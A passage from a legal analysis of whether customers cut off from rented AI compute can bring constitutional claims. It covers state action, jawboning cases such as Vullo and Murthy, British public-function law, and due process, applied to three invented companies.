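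Judge Daniel Collins dissented in part, relying on *Skinner*. He argued that Section 230 gives platforms a special immunity that lets them remove other people's speech on an enormous scale. The nonprofit alleged that White House officials had singled out a group of speakers that included its founder, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and that Meta had reported back on what it was doing about them. Collins thought the immunity and these contacts together were enough for the First Amendment to apply. The majority replied that Section 230 protects platforms equally when they leave posts up, so it does not favor removal.

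The nonprofit's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Meta's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) attributed the company's actions mainly to decisions by independent fact-checkers. The Court declined in June 2025, which leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it. No American court appears to have applied these tests to a company that rents out AI compute.

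Two older cases that the Ninth Circuit discussed are closer to compute restrictions. In *Mathis v. Pacific Gas & Electric*, a private utility barred a contractor's employee from a nuclear power plant because it suspected him of using or selling drugs. He alleged that federal regulators had pressed the utility to exclude such people. In 1989 the court allowed the claim to proceed because a specific government policy, even an informal one, could make the exclusion the government's act. He lost in 1996 because he had shown only that the utility knew of the regulators' concern about drugs and wanted to please them.

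In *Carlin Communications v. Mountain States Telephone* (1987), a county attorney in Arizona threatened to prosecute a telephone company unless it cut off a business selling recorded adult messages. The telephone company complied, and the court held that the cut-off was state action. But the telephone company had since adopted its own policy against such messages, and the court let it keep the business off its network on that basis. A customer can therefore prove that the government caused a cut-off and still not get its service back.

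### Alder, Birch and Cedar

The table applies the tests to the three invented cases. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit need not follow its decisions, so those decisions are a weaker guide for Birch in Massachusetts and Cedar in Texas than for Alder in California.

| Test | Alder Robotics (BIS rule) | Birch Lab (official's call) | Cedar Bio (provider's terms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government source of the harm | Yes for the rule, probably no for the provider's mistake | Only if the call caused the suspension | No |
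| Exclusive public function | No | No | No |
| Compulsion or significant encouragement | Strong | Possible | No |
| Joint action | Weak | Weak without a specific agreement | No |
| Entwinement | No | No | No |
| Encouragement as in *Skinner* | Strong | Weak | No |

BIS chose the ownership test and the threshold, and Alder's provider only had to apply them. The provider did not make the kind of judgment that the doctors made in *Blum*. A court could well find that BIS compelled the provider to stop serving companies with a Chinese parent.

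But Alder says that it no longer has a Chinese parent. If so, the rule did not require the cut-off, and the provider made its own mistake. Under *Lugar*, a private party's misuse of a rule cannot support a constitutional claim, so proving that the provider was wrong weakens this version of Alder's case. Alder should instead challenge the scheme itself, by arguing that BIS requires providers to act on ownership records but gives customers no way to correct them.

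The government could also point out that the provider went further than the rule required. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, the provider could have kept renting Alder 750 H100 chips without a license, because 750 × 15,800 is 11,850,000, just under the threshold. BIS would then be responsible for the loss of only about 250 of the 1,000 chips. Alder's position would be stronger if BIS had refused the license or told the provider it considered Alder Chinese-owned.

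Over-enforcement generally counts as private action. BIS does not tell a provider to drop an independent company because a Chinese investor owns 20% of it, so a court would probably see that decision as a private judgment, as in *Sullivan*. Customers cut off this way may therefore have the weakest constitutional claim, even though they have the most reason to complain of unfairness.

Much of Birch's case depends on what the official said. The Commerce Department decides export licenses, so the official has far more power over the provider than a senator has over Meta. A remark about pending licenses in the same call as a complaint about Birch sounds like a threat. But the official did not ask for a suspension, and the provider cited its own "risk review". Call notes showing that the official wanted Birch cut off would help Birch a great deal, as would evidence that the provider had never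 worried about Birch before the call. If the review had started a month before the call, Birch would probably lose.

Cedar fails every test. The voluntary guidance expresses the same kind of general concern that was not enough in *Mathis*, and an employee of the provider made the decision. That could change if Congress protected providers from lawsuits when they close biology accounts, overrode any conflicting contract and required providers to report the customers to a federal agency. No provider would have to close an account, but Cedar could then argue that its case was like *Skinner*.

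None of the three customers benefits from the entwinement test, because officials do not help run the providers. The test might apply if cloud companies set up a joint body to decide which customers were too risky, and federal officials held many of its board seats.

### Whom to sue, and for what

A customer that can prove state action still has to choose a defendant. The provider is the obvious choice because it turned off the chips, but it may also be a victim of government pressure. In *Children's Health Defense*, the Ninth Circuit doubted that a company coerced by the government was the right party to sue, though it did not have to decide. It relied on *Sutton v. Providence St. Joseph Medical Center* (1999), in which a hospital refused to hire a man who would not give his Social Security number, which the hospital said federal law required. The court held that a private employer does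 not become liable as a government actor merely by obeying a generally applicable law.

*Sutton* is a serious problem for Alder's claim against its provider. The compulsion helps Alder show that BIS was responsible, but it also gives the provider its best argument that Alder has sued the wrong party.

Damages are even less likely. Jackson and the Pennsylvania workers sued under Section 1983, a federal statute that covers people acting under state law, but no similar statute covers people acting under federal law. The Supreme Court allowed damages against individual federal officers in *Bivens* (1971), but it has refused for decades to extend that decision. In *Correctional Services v. Malesko* (2001), it rejected such a claim against a private company running a halfway house for the federal prison system. Alder and Birch therefore have almost no chance of winning constitutional damages from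 a provider.

A court order is more realistic. Judge Collins read *Malesko* as leaving claimants free to seek an order against a private company acting for the government. But ordering Alder's provider to restore the chips would help little while the rule still required a license. Alder needs an order against BIS, such as one requiring the agency to review the sale documents and decide whether the rule covers Alder. A provider's arbitration clause would not normally keep Alder from suing BIS in court.

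Congress has barred most APA claims over export controls. Constitutional claims have a better chance, because courts require very clear language before reading a statute to bar them. But suing officials does not remove the state action problem. The patients in *Blum* sued officials and lost because they were trying to hold the officials responsible for private decisions. Alder would do better to challenge what BIS itself did, such as writing a rule with no role for customers.

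With this approach, the Pennsylvania workers got better procedures from the state than they could have won from the insurers. After the appeals court ruled in their favor, the state bureau began giving workers fuller notice and letting them submit a written statement. The insurers did not challenge that part of the ruling, so it stood when the workers lost in the U.S. Supreme Court.

Birch, too, would probably do better to sue the official than the provider, if it ever learns about the call. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) confirmed that an official violates the First Amendment by coercing a company into punishing someone else's speech. Cedar has no official to sue and must rely on its contract.

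### Should courts widen the doctrine?

Supporters of a narrow doctrine argue that it protects private freedom. If the First Amendment bound newspapers, a court could force an editor to print writers whose views the paper rejects. The Ninth Circuit made this point in Meta's favor and added that a company doesn't lose its right to hold a view because the government shares it. The argument is weaker for a compute provider, which expresses much less by renting out chips than an editor does by choosing articles. Still, a provider has a good claim to decide for itself not to host work it considers dangerous.

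A wider doctrine might also discourage sensible precautions. A provider like Cedar's might well ignore voluntary government guidance if using it meant owing a constitutional hearing to everyone the provider turned away. The court in *Mathis* thought companies should be able to respond to a regulator's concerns, even in the hope of avoiding regulation, without becoming the government's agents.

The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Sullivan* that a strict doctrine leaves the regulation of private business to legislatures. The Ninth Circuit likewise suggested that people unhappy with Meta should look to competition, antitrust law or new legislation. Competition would not help Alder much, because every provider has to apply the same export rule.

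The main counterargument is that government can avoid constitutional limits by getting companies to act for it. Under current law, BIS can get a customer cut off by threatening a provider's chip supply, and the customer may have no constitutional claim against anyone. The civil liberties group NYCLU has criticized the requirement that government be "a moving force" behind the specific policy or action, which it calls a "constriction" of the state action doctrine.

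Douglas's point about adding up the links between company and state is also somewhat persuasive here. Alder's provider acts under a federal definition, at a federal threshold, and stands to lose future exports if it judges wrongly. Any one of these might be ordinary regulation, but together they leave the provider with little to decide. Some legal scholars go much further and argue that all private power depends on government, because courts enforce property and contract rights. That argument seems too broad, since it would turn every refusal to do business into a constitutional question.

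A modest widening of what counts as government action would probably be enough. Courts could hold government responsible when it sets the test for cutting off customers and punishes companies for keeping those who fail it, while sparing the company that complied. This would help Alder without giving Cedar's provider new constitutional duties. Judges would have to treat responsibility for a decision and liability for it as separate questions, as the court in *Sutton* came close to doing. The change would do less for customers dropped by overcautious providers, unless courts also accepted that a lopsided penalty can encourage over-enforcement enough to count as government action.

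### The British approach

British courts put more weight on what a body does. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1986), Datafin, a company bidding for a printing firm, had accused a rival bidder of breaking the City of London's takeover code. The panel that enforced the code rejected the complaint. The panel had no statutory powers and no contract with the bidders, and the judge Sir John Donaldson remarked that it operated "without visible means of legal support".

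The Court of Appeal held that judges could review the panel's decisions anyway, because the panel regulated an important part of the financial market, the government had chosen to rely on it, and public bodies could punish companies that defied it. Datafin still lost, because the panel had done nothing unlawful. In 1993, the Court of Appeal set an important limit when it refused to review the Jockey Club's decision to disqualify the Aga Khan's racehorse, largely because the club's power over him came from an agreement.

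The Human Rights Act 1998 takes a similar approach. It requires public authorities to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, and section 6(3)(b) extends this duty to anyone "certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature". Section 6(5) excludes a particular act by such a body if "the nature of the act is private", so a company can be a public authority for part of its work and a private business for the rest.

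*YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007) showed that this test could produce a result similar to that of the American tests, although it sounds much more generous. The council had a legal duty to arrange care for YL, an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. It placed her in a private home and paid most of the fees. The company that ran the home told her to leave after a dispute with her family. By 3–2, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the company was not performing a public function. The majority saw a business providing a service for profit under a contract. Lord Bingham and Baroness Hale dissented, stressing that the state had taken responsibility for her care and was paying for it.

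Under these cases, a British customer in Alder's position would probably struggle too. The provider is a commercial business whose power to cut the customer off comes from a contract, and ending that contract looks like a private act. If several cloud companies set up a body, with government support, to decide whom they would all exclude, that body would look much more like the takeover panel. A customer could then ask a British court to review the body's decisions without proving that an official had ordered or encouraged them.

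Parliament reversed the result in *YL* for people in similar positions. The Health and Social Care Act 2008 declared that a private home was performing a public function when it provided care that a public authority had arranged under certain statutes. Legislators could do the same for compute by declaring that a provider performs a public function when it decides whether an export restriction covers a customer. The provider would remain a private business in its other dealings, including decisions like the one that led to Cedar losing its account.

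## When officials press providers informally

Birch Lab, the nonprofit in case B, can avoid much of the state action problem by suing the official who phoned its provider. In a jawboning claim, the government act is the official's own threat or offer, so the customer does not have to sue the provider or show that it is a state actor. But the customer must show that the official used government power to punish or suppress the customer's speech, which may be difficult for a customer that has lost access to chips.

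### From bookshops to insurers

The doctrine began with a dispute over paperback books in Rhode Island. In the 1950s the state set up a commission to protect young people's morals. The commission sent distributors lists of publications it found objectionable and reminded them that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions to the state's attorney general. A police officer then visited to check how they had responded. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but one distributor stopped circulating the listed titles, and several publishers sued.

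The publishers won in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). The Supreme Court held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily, since it reasonably understood the notices as threats. The informality made matters worse because a publisher got no notice or hearing before the commission listed its book, and no judge checked whether the book was obscene. A compute customer could make much the same complaint today.

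In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court extended this protection to pressure on companies that publish nothing. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, offered its members insurance through Lockton, Chubb and Lloyd's of London. One policy covered gun owners even for intentional crimes, and New York law does not allow such coverage. Vullo started investigating in October 2017.

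The rest is what the NRA alleged, and those allegations never went to trial. On 27 February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Vullo met executives from Lloyd's. She told them she wanted to weaken the NRA. She also brought up technical violations across the insurance market that had nothing to do with the NRA, and said her department would be less interested in those if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back.

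In February Lockton's chairman phoned the NRA to say that his company would stop doing business with it because it feared losing its New York license. In April Vullo sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. A press release the same day urged them to join the companies that had already cut ties. By 9 May Lockton and Chubb had signed settlements with the department, and Lloyd's had announced that it was ending its dealings with the NRA.

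All nine justices agreed that this conduct, if it happened, violated the First Amendment. A claimant must describe conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the claimant's speech. Offers of leniency also count. Justice Sonia Sotomayor adopted the government lawyers' point that the Constitution does not distinguish "comply or I'll prosecute" from "comply and I'll look the other way".

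Vullo replied that she was enforcing the law against real violations, and that selling insurance is not speech. Neither argument got the claim dismissed, because the NRA alleged that she was using her enforcement powers to silence its advocacy.

Lower courts often use four factors to tell coercion from persuasion, and the justices accepted them as a rough guide. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that a threat of future regulation can also be coercive. No factor is decisive, and Justice Neil Gorsuch warned judges against examining each one in isolation. The table applies the factors to the two Supreme Court cases and to Birch.

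| Factor | *Bantam Books* | *Vullo*, as alleged | Birch Lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording and tone | Notices phrased almost as orders | A private offer, then polite letters | "Worry" about a release, but no request to suspend |
| Power over the company | Could recommend prosecution | Could investigate, bring charges and negotiate fines | The official's department decides the provider's export licenses |
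| Company's reaction | Stopped circulating the books | Agreed to scale back, later cut all ties | Suspended Birch two days later, citing a "risk review" |
| Mention of consequences | Cooperation would avoid a referral to prosecutors | Leniency on unrelated violations | Mention of pending licenses |

Birch's case is weakest on the official's wording, because the official could say the licenses came up only because they were next on the agenda. But Vullo's letters were also polite, and the Supreme Court read them in light of her meeting with Lloyd's.

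### How much pressure is too much?

Lower courts disagreed for decades about how strong a threat had to be. Genevieve Lakier, in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), traced two lines of cases. In one, judges asked whether the official meant to suppress speech through a private company. In the other, they also asked whether the company could reasonably have refused, sometimes borrowing the demanding test from *Blum*, the nursing home case.

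The stricter approach could produce odd results. In the 1990s National Public Radio dropped a series of commentaries by Mumia Abu-Jamal, a prisoner on death row, hours before the first was due to air. He sued, alleging that members of Congress had threatened the network's funding. A federal court dismissed the case because no individual member controlled the network, so it still had a choice about whether to air them.

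In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against Thomas Dart, a sheriff who had pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried sex ads. Dart had no power to prosecute the companies for the federal crimes he hinted at, and their executives denied that he had coerced them. The court still found a First Amendment violation, and compared his method to killing someone by cutting off their oxygen. AI developers depend on compute much as Backpage depended on card payments.

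Lakier argues that *Vullo* settles the disagreement. On her reading, officials may never deliberately use a threat or a promised benefit to get a company to suppress speech that the First Amendment bars them from suppressing themselves. This holds even if the threat is small or doesn't work. She favors a strict rule because intermediaries often care much less about the speech than the speaker does. A cloud company with large chip orders awaiting a license is unlikely to risk them for one nonprofit's account.

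Lakier concedes that courts may read the decision more narrowly, because the justices stayed close to the facts and presented their ruling as settled law. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* took a less hopeful view of how much the case resolved. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, and that courts must still ask how it affected the claimant's speech.

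Lakier is probably right about modest threats and offers of leniency, given how the justices treated the offer to Lloyd's. Her point about failed threats may matter less in practice, because a customer would struggle to show an injury a court could remedy if the provider ignored the official and kept the account open.

### Warnings, advice and daily contact

Officials need to be able to warn providers about real dangers. Suppose a government security agency finds that someone is using a rented server to hack into hospital networks. The agency can send the provider the evidence and urge it to close the account. The provider may well do so, but it would be responding to the evidence and not to a threat.

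In *Missouri v. Biden* (2023), the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that officials could violate the First Amendment by "significantly encouraging" social media companies to remove posts, even without threatening them. The law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat objected that, under this test, the FBI would violate the Constitution by persuading a platform to close an account run by ISIS. The Supreme Court later reversed the judgment on other grounds, and in *Vullo* it continued to require coercion.

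An official can reduce the risk of a jawboning claim by explaining the evidence and legal basis for a concern and making clear that the provider is free to disagree. Lakier points out that the Rhode Island commission never explained why it objected to particular books, so distributors could not judge its claims for themselves. The official who called about Birch could have described a specific security flaw without bringing up the licenses in the same call.

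Some threats are lawful too. BIS can warn the provider of Alder Robotics, the company in case A, that the provider will face penalties if it serves a covered customer without a license. The warning is coercive, but BIS is enforcing a rule about ownership, not trying to silence Alder. Alder therefore has no jawboning claim unless it can show that BIS singled it out for its speech.

Long relationships between companies and regulators are harder to classify. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written before the Supreme Court decided *Vullo*, the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba argued that the *Bantam Books* approach assumes officials and companies keep their distance. But platforms often give government agencies special channels for reporting content. In *O'Handley*, the case about California's reports to Twitter, the company acted on 98% of the state's requests, but the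 court still treated the decisions as Twitter's own.

Compute providers are developing the same kind of relationship with BIS. A provider that needs licenses for new chips, and may need permission to keep existing customers, will talk to the agency constantly. It may learn which customers worry officials without anyone threatening it. A court looking for a single coercive remark could easily miss this influence.

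Bloch-Wehba saw some appeal in state action tests, which can take account of the whole relationship between government and company, but warned that companies might stop cooperating voluntarily if cooperation brought constitutional duties. She preferred legislation requiring cooperation on open and accountable terms, although she thought it would be very hard to pass. For compute, such legislation would at least let customers read the rules behind a restriction.

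### Proving what happened on the phone

A customer cannot successfully challenge even a clearly unlawful threat unless it can prove the threat. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court's name for the New Orleans case, two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Court voted 6–3 to dismiss the case without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone.

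The plaintiffs wanted an order covering the officials' future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a particular platform would soon restrict a particular plaintiff's speech because of a particular official. Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials.

Of the plaintiffs, the health activist Jill Hines came closest to linking her restrictions to government pressure. Facebook had restricted her while the White House was pressing it about Covid-19 posts. But the majority thought most of the links were weak, and the pressure had largely eased by the time she sued. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two others, thought her evidence was good enough. He warned that officials would learn they could get away with coercion if they were subtle.

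Birch is in a better position than most of the *Murthy* plaintiffs because it can point to one official, one provider and one suspension that is still in force. However, the provider says it acted on its own risk review, and open AI models are the sort of thing a provider might review without an official asking it to.

Besides the call notes and the start date of the review, Birch would want any messages the provider's staff exchanged between the call and the suspension. Birch would also want to know whether the provider kept other customers with similar projects, and what happened to the provider's licenses after the suspension. A message telling Commerce that the account was closed would be especially useful, because a provider has little reason to report a purely private decision.

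This material is hard to get. Birch can ask Commerce for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but a phone call may leave none. Agencies can also withhold much of their internal discussion, and the 2018 export control statute generally keeps license applications confidential. Courts let claimants demand documents from the other side, but usually only after the claimant has set out enough facts to make the claim plausible, and Birch might need those same documents to do that.

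The NRA got past this stage partly because a confidential source had told it what happened, as Lakier notes. Birch might also be able to expose the call through its contract claim, even if that claim is worth very little. If Birch starts arbitration over the suspension, the arbitrator can order the provider to explain the risk review and hand over documents about it.

The provider is the obvious witness, but it has good reasons to stay quiet. Lakier observes that companies under pressure rarely sue, because regulators can make trouble for them in many other ways. Visa and Mastercard did not sue Sheriff Dart, and the insurers did not sue Vullo. Birch's provider still needs its export licenses, and admitting that it gave in to a threat would embarrass it in front of other customers.

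Claimants have an easier time when officials act openly. In 2025 federal judges in Washington struck down executive orders against several law firms, including Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey, and the government appealed. The orders made government contractors disclose their dealings with the firms, which gave clients a strong reason to leave. Because the orders were public, the firms didn't need a witness to prove this pressure. The Pentagon's 2026 order telling contractors to stop dealing with the AI company Anthropic was also public.

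Officials occasionally publicize their own pressure. In October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and that Apple had complied. The app's developer sued in December. Officials who quietly call a provider about a compute customer are unlikely to announce it.

### What a court could order

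The NRA won in the Supreme Court but then lost its case in the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York. In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), that court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier decisions had made it clear that their conduct was unlawful.

Earlier cases had dealt with pressure on speakers or on companies that carried their words, such as book distributors and billboard owners. The Second Circuit found that no decision before 2018 clearly barred a regulator from pressing a speaker's business partners over something that was not speech. The judges added that they had got the question wrong themselves in 2022, so they could hardly expect Vullo to have known the answer. On 23 February 2026, nearly eight years after the NRA sued, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to SCOTUSblog's *National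 Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

An official who does the same thing now will find it harder to claim ignorance, because officials have had notice since *Vullo*. But Birch is dealing with a federal official, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow constitutional damages claims against federal officers for retaliating against speech. A state regulator who threatened Birch's provider would run a greater risk of having to pay damages than a federal official would.

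Birch can still seek a court order, since qualified immunity applies only to damages. The order might require Commerce to withdraw any threat and tell the provider that its licenses do not depend on how it treats Birch. Birch would have to persuade the judge that this would probably help, because the provider is not the defendant and could keep the account closed for its own reasons. The *Murthy* majority likewise noted that platforms would remain free to enforce their policies whatever the court ordered officials to do.

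Some members of Congress want to make suing easier. The Censorship Accountability Act, a House bill from 2023, would have let people sue federal employees for violating their First Amendment rights. In September 2025 Democratic senators proposed the No Political Enemies Act, which would protect people the federal government targets for their political speech. A month later Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, announced plans for a JAWBONE Act that would let people seek damages for censorship through private companies. None of these appears to have become law.

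President Trump also signed an order in January 2025 that forbids federal officials from unconstitutionally restricting Americans' speech. Like most executive orders, it doesn't give anyone a right to sue.

A right to damages would matter a good deal to Birch because it would give the official a personal reason to be careful and let Birch sue over a suspension that had already ended. But it would not solve the problem of proof, so a bill would be more useful if it also made agencies record their contacts with providers.

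### Is using compute a form of speech?

All these claims depend on speech, and training or running an AI model may not count as speech. No American appeals court appears to have decided the question. The closest precedents come from disputes in the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software, including by posting it online.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expressive, and that the government's export licensing scheme for encryption was an unlawful restraint on publication. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers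 use it to exchange ideas.

But code also makes machines do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a website had posted a program that unlocked DVD copy protection. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because Congress had targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

Training a model looks more like running a program than publishing one. It produces a huge file of numbers, called weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute these weights, largely because they instruct machines rather than communicate ideas to people. Peter Salib, also a law professor, has argued that even a model's outputs are not protected speech, since no person is expressing anything through them.

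Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should protect much of what AI systems produce, partly because people have a right to receive information. Courts have not settled the question. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

Even if computation is not speech, it may be necessary for speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. Ink expresses nothing by itself, but a special tax on it burdens the press, which needs ink to publish. A developer can argue that taking away its chips likewise burdens whatever it was going to publish.

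*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) is the main authority against this argument. Officials in New York State wanted to close an adult bookstore for a year because people were using it for prostitution. The owners said this would stop them selling books. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the officials because the closure was a response to prostitution and the owners could sell their books elsewhere. Two justices in the majority added that the case would be different if the officials had used prostitution as a pretext for closing the store because of its books.

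BIS's November rule looks much more like the law in *Arcara*. It restricts large amounts of compute based on who owns the customer, and a company can publish its research without those chips. The call about Birch looks more like the pretext, since the official was worried about something Birch was about to publish.

*Vullo* helps here because insurance was not speech either. The NRA had to show only that the regulator targeted its insurance to punish its advocacy. A company that uses chips to control warehouse robots could therefore bring a claim if an official had its account closed because its founder had criticized export policy. Judges would not need to decide whether controlling robots is expression.

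Birch cannot rely on motive as easily, because the official objected to the model and not to Birch's opinions. If a court agreed with Rozenshtein about weights, Commerce could say it was trying to stop a dangerous tool from spreading. Birch's best reply is that a release usually also includes source code and a research paper, and that the official tried to prevent all of it.

The official would also have trouble pointing to any rule that Birch was about to break. The export regulations generally do not cover software that anyone can freely download. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, exempted weights that developers had published. In *Corley* the government could at least rely on an act of Congress. An official who uses license applications to stop a release that no rule forbids comes close to what Lakier calls constitutional evasion.

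Birch therefore has a reasonably good claim if it can get the call notes and they link the licenses to the release. Without the notes, Birch could show only that the official was worried, the provider was cautious and there was a gap of two days. That might be enough for a court to let the case continue, but probably not for Birch to win. Jackson's approach would also let the official try to show that they would have made the call regardless of Birch's speech, for example because someone had stolen Birch's passwords and was using its account to attack other companies.

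### When the pressure has nothing to do with speech

Suppose the official had called about Alder's robots and had no interest in anything Alder published. Alder could suffer the same loss as Birch but have no First Amendment claim. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, were in this position during Operation Choke Point.

The Justice Department began Operation Choke Point in 2013 to investigate banks and payment companies that handled money for merchants it suspected of fraud. It had some reason to, since a few banks had ignored clear signs that merchants were taking money from people's accounts without permission. But lawful payday lenders also began losing their bank accounts, and they accused bank regulators of pressing banks to drop the whole industry.

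One of those regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had published a list in 2011 of business types it associated with high-risk payments. The list included payday loans, ammunition sales and Ponzi schemes. The FDIC withdrew it in July 2014, saying people had misunderstood it. The FDIC's inspector general later concluded that the agency's staff had played only a small part in the Justice Department's operation.

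The lenders' trade association and a large lender, Advance America, sued the regulators in June 2014. In 2015 Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed their APA claims because the regulators' informal guidance was not a final decision that courts can review under the statute. Alder could lose for the same reason, since a phone call is even less formal than a guidance document.

Kessler let the lenders pursue a due process claim. Damage to a business's reputation is not enough to support such a claim, but if officials also deprive the business of something more, such as access to the banking system, it may be entitled to notice and a hearing. This theory does not depend on speech, so a compute customer could use it too.

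But in 2017 Kessler refused to order the regulators to stop while the case continued, because the lenders also had too little evidence that pressure from regulators had caused banks to close their accounts. Banks had their own reasons to avoid payday lenders, just as platforms had reasons to remove false medical claims.

The Justice Department said in August 2017 that the operation was over. The FDIC settled with the lenders in May 2019 and paid them nothing, but it acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies and said that threats meant to cut lawful businesses off from banking had no place at the agency.

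Alder could not easily use ordinary tort law instead. Someone who threatens a company into breaking off a business relationship can often be liable for damages, but federal law generally protects federal employees from such claims over their official work. Federal law lets people sue the government itself for many wrongs, but not for interfering with a contract.

The jawboning bills would not help Alder either, because they protect only speech. The FDIC's response to Operation Choke Point might be a better model. In 2015 it told examiners to put in writing any recommendation that a bank close a customer's account, and to explain its legal basis. If Commerce had a similar rule for calls to compute providers, Alder and Birch would at least have a document to ask for.

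## What notice and hearing the Constitution requires

A due process claim does not depend on speech, so it is open to Alder Robotics, which lost its chips in case A because of a rule about ownership. Alder first has to persuade a court that BIS was responsible for the cut-off. The court then asks whether the government took away something that counts as liberty or property and, if so, what procedure it owed. A company can lose because what was taken does not count as property, in which case the court does not consider whether the government treated it fairly.

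### A disputed utility bill

Courts define property more broadly than most people do. A person can have property in a benefit, such as a public job, if a law or contract entitles them to keep it. Hoping to keep it isn't enough, so in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a teacher on a one-year contract at a state university had no property in being rehired.

Willie and Mary Craft had a better claim. In October 1972 they moved into a house in Memphis that had once been a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electric meters. The city's utility began sending them two bills a month, one addressed to a "Willie C. Craft" who did not exist. The Crafts paid a contractor to combine the meters, but he did the work wrong and the second bill kept coming. The utility cut off their service five times. Mrs. Craft missed work to visit its offices, where nobody could explain the problem or tell her who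 could.

In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the Crafts had a property interest in their utility service because Tennessee law let a utility cut off a customer only for good cause, and not while the customer genuinely disputed the bill. Before cutting off service, the utility therefore had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee with authority to correct it. It did not have to provide a judge or a formal hearing, and it could still cut off service if the bill proved correct.

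The utility replied that customers could sue. The Court thought lawsuits were too slow to prevent a wrongful cut-off, and the sums in dispute were usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A compute customer may have millions of dollars at stake, but a startup could easily run out of money before an arbitrator decides its case.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought homeowners did not need to be told how to complain about a bill, and his point applies even more to companies with lawyers. Alder knows how to complain, but the provider takes a risk by believing it, and BIS, which could settle the matter, has no procedure for hearing from Alder.

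The Crafts also had the advantage that the city of Memphis owned their utility, which had stopped denying that it was part of government. Catherine Jackson lacked that advantage when a private utility in Pennsylvania disconnected her.

### Does Alder have property in its chips?

Alder's contract probably gives it a weaker entitlement to continued service than Tennessee law gave the Crafts. If the provider can end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice, as AWS and Google Cloud can under their standard terms, Alder may have a property interest in only about a month of service. A fixed-term reservation would help Alder here, as it does in a contract claim.

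Alder can reply with *Truax v. Raich* (1915). Arizona required larger employers to draw at least 80% of their workers from voters and native-born citizens, and an Austrian cook named Mike Raich was going to lose his job as a result. The state pointed out that his employer could fire him at any time anyway. The Supreme Court answered that an employer's freedom to end a job does not give the state the same freedom. Alder can likewise argue that the provider's right to leave the contract does not justify the government in ending it. The analogy is imperfect because *Truax* was about discrimination, not hearings.

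BIS would probably also argue that it regulated the provider and affected Alder only indirectly. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's approval for Medicare and Medicaid, which meant that its residents would probably have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the officials had acted against the home. A data center's customers would be in a similar position if BIS refused the center new chips because its security was poor. But the November rule's restrictions depend on who owns the customer. If Alder has a Chinese parent, it is the company BIS wants to keep from using the chips, and the provider is only the means of doing so. This seems a good answer to *O'Bannon*, though no court appears to have considered it in an export control case.

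Alder could not insist on a hearing about the rule itself. In *Bi-Metallic Investment v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court let Colorado raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing from each owner. Seven years earlier, in *Londoner v. Denver*, it had required a hearing for landowners when the city determined what each owed for paving a street. BIS could therefore decide without a hearing that companies with Chinese parents should be kept off large clusters. But whether Alder still has a Chinese parent is a question about one company, and Alder knows more about the answer than BIS does.

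### How much procedure is enough?

Judges usually use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure the government owes a person. They consider how much the decision matters to that person, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how much a better procedure would help, and how much it would burden the government, including any harm to the government's aims.

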